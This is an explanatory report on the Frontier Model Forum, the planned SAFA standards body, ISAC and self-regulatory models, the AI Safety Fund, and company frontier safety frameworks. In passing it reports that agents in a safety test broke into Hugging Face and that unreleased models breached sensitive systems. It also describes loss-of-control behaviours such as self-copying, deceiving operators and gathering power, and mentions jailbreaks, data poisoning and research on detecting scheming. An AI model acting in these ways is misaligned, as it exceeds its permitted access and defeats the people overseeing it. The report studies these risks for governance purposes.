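# What industry bodies for frontier AI safety do, and how their remit has changed since 2023

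## What an industry safety body is

An industry body for frontier AI safety is an organisation through which competing AI developers jointly address the most severe risks of their most advanced models. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit founded in 2023. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) fund it through fees. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a second body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that its planners hope to launch it by early 2027.

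### Frontier AI and its severe risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and those close behind them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous ability. A developer can therefore qualify without having the best model in the world.

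*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts the Forum's test with laws that use a measurable threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while a model learns. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and single out developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The results of the two methods diverge as the field advances. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first publicly disclosed model to reach the European threshold and remains above it permanently, but a new model that only equalled GPT-4 would fail the Forum's test today.

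Industry bodies address only some of the risks of general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups the full range of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of labour markets. The Forum concentrates on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and on advanced cyberattacks, and its more recent publications also cover models that act outside human control.

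The worry about weapons is largely that AI will reduce the expertise needed to make them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that this is happening with dangerous pathogens as AI gets better at tasks such as pathogen design. In cyberattacks, a capable model can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, which lets unskilled attackers do skilled work. Loss of control covers cases where no human intends the harm. For example, a model might copy itself without permission, deceive its operators or accumulate access and power that nobody gave it. The same review lists these behaviours among the "red lines" that several international initiatives want developers to guard against in advance.

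### Why competitors cooperate

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a disaster at a single developer could bring public anger and heavy restrictions on the whole industry. A developer that spends less on safety keeps the savings, while its competitors suffer most of the harm, so each company has reason to take less care than the group would want. The article concludes that the firms need some way to police one another, or at least to share information that prevents catastrophic mistakes. It finds the "germ" of such an arrangement in the Forum, but considers it still very far from resembling the body that US nuclear operators run for the same purpose.

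The damage can also be more direct than a loss of reputation. During a safety test in 2026, a group of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and code. 李佳 (Li Jia) relayed the episode from The Information in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly caused breaches of sensitive computer systems, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*.

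A second reason to cooperate is that attackers move between providers. Someone banned by one company can open an account with another, and each company sees only the part of a campaign that passes through its own service. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, may also work on other companies' models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum's members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks, which would be of little use if each jailbreak worked on only one company's models.

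Competition law, however, makes companies wary of private talks with their rivals. The United States gives some legal protection to firms that exchange warnings about cyberattacks, but *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that it may not cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from. A standing body with lawyers and written rules reduces the legal risk, but it cannot extend the protection.

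### Five things a joint body can do

The possible functions of an industry safety body, from least to most binding on its members, are publishing guidance, funding research, exchanging confidential information, coordinating action against attackers, and setting rules with penalties.

The Frontier Model Forum issues guidance in briefs and technical reports, which companies, including its own members, are free to ignore. It has workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risk, on the security of AI systems, and on safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules that set a model's required safeguards according to what it can do.

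Funding research does not affect how a company builds or releases its models. The Frontier Model Forum funds independent research on reducing the risks of frontier models through its AI Safety Fund, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes. As of September 2024, the Forum's *Membership* criteria required members to support its safety work financially for at least three years.

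Companies take a greater risk when they exchange confidential information, because a rival could use a weakness that a company admits in its own model against it. All the Forum's members signed an agreement on such exchanges in March 2025. Sharing is voluntary, but a company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or designing tests.

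The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which are easily confused. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions among companies or between companies and governments, and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened, usually because a law requires it. California, for instance, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. The Forum warns that companies will share less voluntarily if doing so triggers a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, but the Forum's members have an interest in the matter because they would have to file the reports.

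In coordinated action, members respond to an attacker together as well as sharing information. They might close accounts, block a route of attack or change a safeguard, so that the attacker cannot simply move to another member's service. To do this, they need threat intelligence, which is evidence about who is attacking, how they do it and what traces they leave. Sabin (2026) reported in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations issued an open letter in August 2026 urging governments and technology companies to act on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Such a letter shows willingness to act but does not commit the signatories to any particular step.

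Under rules with penalties, a member no longer makes the final decision. The three companies behind SAFA are planning a body of this type. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they first sought federal oversight and then turned to an organisation of their own, modelled on the self-regulator for American stockbrokers. How much such rules achieve depends heavily on who checks compliance. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates the feasibility of various governance mechanisms for AI models in use under four scenarios, and finds industry self-regulation the weakest. It is the only scenario that blocks any mechanism outright, and it blocks three because each needs a trusted third party to make a company's assurances credible. But the rating assumes that the industry has no independent certifier, so a consortium that set up accredited laboratories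 or independent auditors could do better.

### Trade associations, ISACs and self-regulatory organisations

Industries have long had bodies for this kind of work, and three types are relevant here. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets firms in one sector exchange security warnings. A self-regulatory organisation is run by the industry, sets rules for its members and can punish breaches, usually under a government regulator. A trade association is the most familiar type and the loosest.

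| | Trade association | ISAC | Self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Member companies | Member companies | Its own board, under a government regulator |
| Who must join | Nobody | Nobody | Every firm in the regulated business |
| What a rule-breaker faces | Loss of membership at most | Loss of membership and of access to warnings | Fines, or exclusion from the business |

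The Forum is legally a trade association. It has US tax status as a "business league", a non-profit group whose activities must improve business conditions in some line of trade. Representatives of the member companies sit on its board. The tax rules would allow it to lobby, but it says it does not. The Forum describes its work as a public benefit, which it may well be, but its legal form exists to serve an industry's common interests and gives the public no seat. To join, companies must show that they have safety reviews capable of delaying or stopping a release. The September 2024 membership criteria list no penalty for a member that later lets those reviews lapse.

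Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) date from a US presidential directive of May 1998, after which the federal government asked each critical infrastructure sector to set up its own organisation for sharing warnings, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. The council now has 28 member organisations. ISACs are private bodies governed by their members.

FS-ISAC, which serves banks and other financial firms, is an example of how an information-sharing centre works. Under its *Operating Rules*, a bank that spots an attack can choose to submit what it knows. Analysts check the technical traces against other reports and send out an alert that does not name the bank. A colour code limits who may see the alert. Red information stays with its original recipients, while amber, the default, may go only to colleagues who need it and to contractors bound to confidentiality.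 Regulators may not enter the channels, apart from authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own systems. This lets a bank warn its peers about a near miss without disclosing it to its supervisor. If a member uses the centre to discuss prices or commercial plans, the board can end its membership and keep the rest of its annual fee.

Frontier AI has no ISAC of its own, although the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC in July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC without a specific sector. In February 2026 a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency could not give a date for it, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* (2026) was still arguing for such a centre to close the gap in information sharing. The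 information technology sector's own centre argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing ISACs instead of creating a new one. *AI Integrity* proposes a new organisation that would include AI developers, data centre operators and national security agencies, and criticises the Forum's agreement for lacking government participation and legal protection.

The action plan gave part of the job of establishing the AI-ISAC to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department that was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI also tests frontier models, often before their release, by agreement with the developers. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Both are government bodies, so they are relevant here only as partners or possible rivals of the industry's organisations.

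Unlike the other two types, self-regulatory organisations are backed by law. In American securities trading they do much of the daily oversight, while the government's Securities and Exchange Commission inspects their work and approves or rejects their rules, as GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) explains. Membership is compulsory for brokers who deal with the public. The brokers' organisation can fine them and, in serious cases, bar them from the industry, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra* (2017). These penalties work because a broker cannot resign and carry on trading, whereas an AI developer could leave the Forum and go on selling its models. SAFA would have the same problem if it starts without government oversight, as The Information reported it would.

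### Bodies outside the subject

Many other organisations work on AI safety or ethics without focusing on severe risks from the most advanced models. The Partnership on AI promotes the responsible use of AI in general. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) listed it among the initiatives the Forum promised to cooperate with. MLCommons develops benchmarks for many kinds of AI systems, and the Coalition for Secure AI works on security guidance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer Cohere naming both as places where it contributes to industry standards. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group around the chipmaker Nvidia, is harder to classify. In August 2026 it announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic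 Threat Intel Sharing*), so its work overlaps with the Forum's in threat intelligence.

### Replaced, extended or carried out in stages

The Forum's early public work was mostly about guidance, safety frameworks and red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. By 2026, confidential information-sharing and defence against attackers had become prominent, and some members were planning a body to set standards. The central question is whether these changes have replaced the original remit, extended it or merely carried it out in stages.

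The record should look different under each answer. If newer tasks replaced the original remit, the older work should have dwindled as the newer tasks grew. If the remit was extended, the older work should have continued while the companies took on tasks with no basis in their 2023 aims. If the companies were carrying out one plan in stages, each later activity should have a basis in the founding documents, and only the timing needs explaining.

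The Frontier Model Forum itself favours the last account. Its *Progress Update* quotes a founding mandate to create "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders", written about twenty months before the agreement of March 2025. This is good evidence for that account as far as information sharing is concerned, even allowing for an organisation's wish to present its history as consistent. In 2024, however, the Forum's *Our mission* set out three aims, on best practices, research and information sharing, all concerning "frontier AI safety". The current version keeps the three aims but changes that phrase in each to "safety and security". Neither version mentions joint action against attackers or penalties for members.

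## 2023 and 2024: the Frontier Model Forum and its first mandate

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments on AI safety, including one to set up or join a body like the Frontier Model Forum. Four of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the Forum five days later. The other three were Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection.

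### The White House commitments

The eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) include red-teaming major new models, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and guarding the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers a thief could use to run a copy). The companies also agreed to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study societal risks such as bias, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

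In the second commitment, the companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they could develop and adopt common standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information on new capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get round safeguards, but the wording did not require it, so a company could arguably have kept its promise by joining a body that only issued guidance. Still, attacks on safeguards and the adoption of standards, which became prominent subjects in 2025 and 2026, were both on the companies' agenda before the Forum existed.

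The document names nobody to check whether the companies keep their commitments, and it sets no penalty for breaking them. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said it would pursue legislation. The more immediate benefit may have been legal reassurance. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the research organisation GovAI, suggested that the government's endorsement of information sharing might ease fears that antitrust law would limit cooperation on safety. However, an endorsement is weaker than an antitrust exemption, and a later administration could withdraw it.

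### From four objectives to three mandates

The founders set out four core objectives in their joint announcement of 26 July (Anthropic, 2023). The first was to advance safety research and enable "independent, standardized evaluations", tests that do not depend on the developer's own judgement and give comparable results for different models. The second was to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and to help the public understand the technology. The third was to share knowledge about "trust and safety risks" with policymakers, academics, civil society and companies. The fourth was to support the use of AI to address problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

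Much of this wording came from the White House document. The fourth objective gives the same three examples as the eighth commitment, in the same order, and the second objective's passage on public understanding closely follows that commitment too. The phrase "trust and safety risks" comes from the heading of the second commitment. The founders seem to have designed the Forum partly to help them jointly keep promises they had made five days earlier, which would explain why a body for the most severe risks included cancer detection in its original objectives.

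The announcement also included a narrower plan for the first year, covering best practices, safety research and information sharing. The founders planned to start the research with a public library of tests and benchmarks, and to study subjects such as resistance to hostile inputs and methods for understanding what happens inside a model. For information sharing, they planned "trusted, secure mechanisms" that would follow the cybersecurity practice of responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public.

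The table compares the four objectives with the mandates that the Frontier Model Forum states today.

| | Objectives of July 2023 | Mandates today |
|---|---|---|
| Best practices | Identify them, and help the public understand the technology | Identify them, and support the development of standards |
| Research | Advance safety research and enable independent, standardised evaluations | Advance the science of frontier AI safety and security |
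| Sharing knowledge | Work with policymakers, academics, civil society and companies on trust and safety risks | Facilitate information sharing on safety and security among government, academia, civil society and industry |
| Applications | Support uses of AI against society's greatest challenges | None |

The Forum's mandates today are closer to its one-year plan than to its original objectives, and cover the plan's three areas in the same order. The Forum still listed the objective on applications in October 2023 but had dropped it by some point in 2024. This made little difference, because the companies had their own commercial reasons to build useful applications. The Forum also dropped the passage on public understanding. The mandates no longer include the aim of independent, standardised evaluations, but the Forum's research fund kept it as one of its purposes.

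The Forum has since added standards and security to its mandate. In 2023 the founders mentioned cyber threats, alongside climate change, as a problem that AI could help solve. The Forum now treats advanced cyber threats as one of the main risks it exists to manage. This change began early. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a brief on basic security practices from July 2024 and another on AI for cyber defence from that November. The Forum has also narrowed its focus to weapons and cyberattacks, whereas the founders wanted safety practices for "a wide range of potential risks".

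Information sharing took longer than planned. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, published in October 2023, said the founders were developing a process for disclosing vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities to one another. Some of them had already found capabilities that mattered for national security. The member companies did not sign an agreement on such exchanges until March 2025, about eight months after the Forum's first year ended.

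### Who could join

The founders opened membership to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and were willing to contribute to joint work. The text that Anthropic published required a frontier model to exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this would exclude a model as soon as it became the most advanced one in existence. The current twelve-month test avoids this problem. The Frontier Model Forum says it made the current definition broader so that more organisations could contribute.

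Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum required them, like the founders, to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and that they had a record of building safety measures into development. The first condition is looser than the one in the founding announcement, since a company could meet it before it had a frontier model. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented membership as a continuation of the company's work for a "safer and open AI ecosystem". Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, stressed innovation and safeguards. Neither announced a new safety measure. With Amazon and Meta, the Forum included six of the seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, all except Inflection, and the membership has stayed at six.

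By September 2024 the entry conditions were more detailed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an applicant had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks, and to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It also had to show that it supported safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. Outsiders can compare the published guidelines with what the company does, so these conditions require more than a general statement of good intent. But the criteria do not specify who judges an applicant's evidence. If the board decides, companies are judging a competitor's safety record.

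### Who controls the Forum and pays for it

Each member company has one representative on the Frontier Model Forum's board. The *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six, four of whom have titles in policy or public affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Microsoft's representative is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director from its cloud business. People in such posts can speak for their companies to governments and are well placed to negotiate agreements between competitors, but they also have a duty to their employers.

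The founders had planned some outside influence. In July 2023 they promised an Advisory Board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide the Forum's strategy. They repeated the promise that October, and in May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* page still listed the board as due "over the coming months". The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board. The advisers would have had no power to make decisions, but they could have objected in public when the companies' shared interests differed from the public's.

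The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in the first year and 61% in the second, and administration for most of the rest. If the fees of six members supplied all the 2025 revenue, they averaged $500,000 each. That is a small expense for companies of this size, but with equal fees, the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if one member left. Members must support its work for at least three years, which gives the staff some protection from a member that dislikes a particular report.

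Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post, is funded through a trust. Rumman Chowdhury, who headed the organisation Humane Intelligence, described the arrangement in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023). Meta pays money into the trust, which decides how to spend it and who sits on the board. The board can make decisions that Meta has to follow. The Forum has no similar body between the companies and the people who direct its work.

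Although the Forum has a policy against lobbying, it takes part in policymaking. It submitted five public comments to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, including one on the administration's AI Action Plan, and testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Answering an official request for comment is different from pressing legislators to vote for a bill, so these activities don't necessarily breach the policy. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard, defines lobbying more broadly, so that any attempt to influence policymaking can count (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be ...*). Some of the submissions would qualify under that definition. The policy covers only the Forum, so its members can still lobby for themselves.

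### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's largest early project was the AI Safety Fund, a research fund. In October 2023 the four founders and a group of philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to it, and the Forum's annual report later put its size at $12 million. The fund was several times larger than the Forum's yearly revenue. The philanthropic donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (whose organisation, Schmidt Sciences, appears in later lists) and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

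The founders linked the fund to another of their White House commitments, to help outsiders find and report weaknesses. It would pay independent researchers in universities, institutes and start-ups to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and better methods of red-teaming. To separate the companies from the choice of projects, the founders had the Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, administer the fund. A committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grant-making experience would advise the institute.

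The AI Safety Fund's first round of research grants began in April 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian invited selected researchers to apply and funded only research on models already in use. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

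Two of the resulting projects dealt with biological weapons, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions combine text with original micrographs and photographs. The questions test whether a model can give practical help when laboratory work on viruses goes wrong, which indicates danger better than textbook knowledge does. SecureBio made them available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Nemesys Insights assembled about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, arranged by the steps an attacker would have to complete, but withheld them pending a review of whether publication would be dangerous. These benchmarks form part of the library the founders had promised, although the most sensitive material cannot be fully public.

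For the second round the fund invited open applications. The call closed in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In June, Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the fund. It awarded the grants in November 2025 and named the recipients on 11 December. Eleven projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received over $5 million in total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists them:

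| Recipient | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Detecting scheming by AI agents without access to their inner workings |
| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect biological threats that mimic proteins |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Decentralised oversight of networks of agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity |
| FAR.AI | Measuring the gap between safety and adversaries in language models |
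| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for experiments designed by AI |
| Morgan State University | Human performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI |
| Nemesys Insights | An industrial control systems benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people |
| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer |
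| University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in governing groups of language models |

The call had covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content, but no project title mentions synthetic content. At least four of the projects concern agents, which the founding announcement did not list among its research subjects. Ten months passed between the deadline and the awards, a long time in a field where companies release new models several times a year.

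The change of administrator also matters for independence because some grantees test the products of the companies that control the Forum, which now manages their grants. In its announcement, the Forum describes the selection as rigorous but does not name the reviewers. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which leaves less than $3 million of the $12 million before administrative costs. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrowly defined projects that remove urgent obstacles to research.

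The Forum also pays for some research directly. In June 2025 it announced a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Novices would attempt a procedure with moderately hazardous biological material, one group with help from a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. The study would test whether AI helps novices more than internet searches do, which a benchmark cannot show. Independent biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide when to release them.

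### First objections and the founders' replies

The Forum launched while governments were considering binding rules. CNN (2023) reported that American and European lawmakers were expected to push for legislation that autumn, and Congress was still debating whether the United States needed an AI regulator (Zakrzewski and Tiku, *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*). Critics suspected that the companies hoped to avoid stronger regulation by acting first. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that regulation "needs to come externally", from a government that represents the people (PYMNTS, *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*). She also thought that fear of machines taking over distracted attention from data theft, surveillance and insecure work. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes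 the Firefox browser, thought the companies were repeating assurances that others had given in the early years of the internet and social media (Griffin, 2023, *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*).

When Confino asked the founders for comment, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft referred him to the press release, and Anthropic did not respond. The founders' public statements at the time contain an answer, though. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in the founding announcement that the technology "requires oversight and governance" and that the Forum could act quickly. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, published with the White House commitments, she described those commitments as a practical contribution to the debate about new laws. On this view, the companies were trying out practices that legislators could later make compulsory.

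This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the founders opposed regulation, especially since they had accepted commitments meant to last only until laws replaced them. It does not address the subtler worry that companies that write the first practices will also shape the laws based on them. Fagan thought regulators would always know less than developers about how the systems work and would have to rely on developers' expertise. He thought policymakers, not the Forum, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

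The founders offered no defence on enforcement. Chowdhury argued that a governing body should be independent and able to make binding decisions, and compared relying on AI developers with "asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change". The comparison is a little unfair, because the founders had proposed a place to exchange knowledge, not a regulator, and companies will share testing methods without the threat of a fine. The objection is much stronger when safety costs a company money or delays a release, because the Forum has no means of holding members to their promises. Chowdhury still called the Forum a step in the right direction and hoped that it would quickly open its membership to governments and civil society, but it has admitted neither.

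## 2023 to 2026: from company safety policies to common frameworks

The Forum cannot fine its members or block a release, so the most detailed rules for a frontier model are usually in its developer's safety framework. Each company writes, interprets and enforces its own framework. The Forum compares the frameworks and describes the practices its members share.

### How a safety framework works

The developer first decides which risks are severe enough to cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, the company works out how the harm could happen, including who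 might cause it and what the model would contribute.

The company then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Thresholds usually describe what a model could help someone do, or could do by itself, because a company that waited for evidence of actual harm would act too late.

To check whether a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI usually starts with automated tests of related skills. It treats the results as a lower bound, because better tools or prompting may bring out abilities the tests missed. Some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI therefore also considers slower and more expensive evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts and evaluations by outside organisations. If the answer is still unclear, it may treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

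Safeguards have to prevent both misuse of the product and theft of the model's weights. In October 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse, which its policy page still describes (Anthropic, 2026). It would limit who could use a model with relaxed safeguards, screen requests and answers in real time, analyse conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. It was also developing a way to share threat intelligence with "relevant partners", five months before the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement. A company can block a jailbreak sooner if another company warns it, so the interest in sharing came partly from the work on safety frameworks.

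Finally, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds sufficient safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. It also requires approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. Neither framework gives an outside body a veto.

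### The biological-weapons threshold at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that could help people make biological weapons. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
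| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could be catastrophic | Meaningful help for novices to create a known biological or chemical threat | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Higher threshold | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention | None for misuse of these weapons |
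| Response at the lower threshold | Protections at least as strong as the company's current ones | Safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | A written safety case, which a company governance body must accept before general release |

The lower thresholds are similar but not interchangeable. Anthropic's wording includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's requires only creating the threat. A model that helped a novice grow a dangerous pathogen but not spread it could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. Google DeepMind bases its threshold on the additional harm expected in particular scenarios, so its staff also need to estimate how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt.

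OpenAI compares the help a model gives with that of the tools available in 2021. Otherwise, each model in a series could seem safe because it was only slightly more helpful than the one before. The threshold still leaves a lot to judgement, and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the same wording in OpenAI's voluntary framework could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

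The differences are greater for new weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, working on a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Its threshold is a model that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The company recommends that any developer with such a model have security roughly at RAND's level SL4, which is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard itself, only to extend its existing protections to more uses and to share the most worrying threats with policymakers.

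All three companies applied the lower threshold, or its early warning, within a few months of one another. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. In June, OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the company's High biological level (Fortune, 2025), and in July the company treated ChatGPT agent as having reached it. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert level, which it sets below the threshold to allow time to prepare. The companies' differently worded thresholds seem to have led to similar practice, at least for help with known weapons.

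### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first proposed responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic published one on 19 September 2023. The policy grouped models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024.

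Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. The signatories included all six current members of the Forum, xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They promised to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. The commitments the White House announced in July 2023 had included red-teaming but no capability thresholds.

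Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twelve had done so by March, including Magic and Nvidia, which signed after Seoul. This was an achievement for a voluntary agreement, although the signatories chose their own thresholds and there was no penalty for missing the deadline. Because of the Seoul commitments, governments expected the whole industry to adopt a practice that had been limited to three developers.

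### What the revisions loosened and tightened

Companies have revised their frameworks frequently since then. The table shows the main changes by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Date | Framework | Loosened | Tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Extended the interval for regular testing from three months to six; dropped a fixed safety margin below thresholds | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; required reports on capabilities and safeguards |
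| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Dropped the duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Stopped tracking persuasion; allowed for weaker requirements if a rival has weaker safeguards | Gave more detail on what counts as sufficient protection |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security must stop | No major change |
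| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Ended the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Required regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | No major change | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Narrowed the threshold for automated research; reduced the number of staff guaranteed a fully unredacted risk report | Required the company to disclose that it has removed material from a public report |

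Some early changes came about because detailed rules were hard to follow. In its policy's first year, Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It reported these lapses itself, judged that they posed minimal risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Rushed tests are probably worse than slightly late ones, so the longer interval is defensible. But Anthropic judged its own breach and then relaxed the rule it had broken, which is a problem with any framework that a company enforces on itself.

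In October 2024, Anthropic also removed a commitment to protect against distillation, the training of another model on its models' outputs, from its basic security standard. It did so because the models covered by the standard were not yet dangerous enough to need it. By 2026, however, adversarial distillation had become one of the Forum's main concerns.

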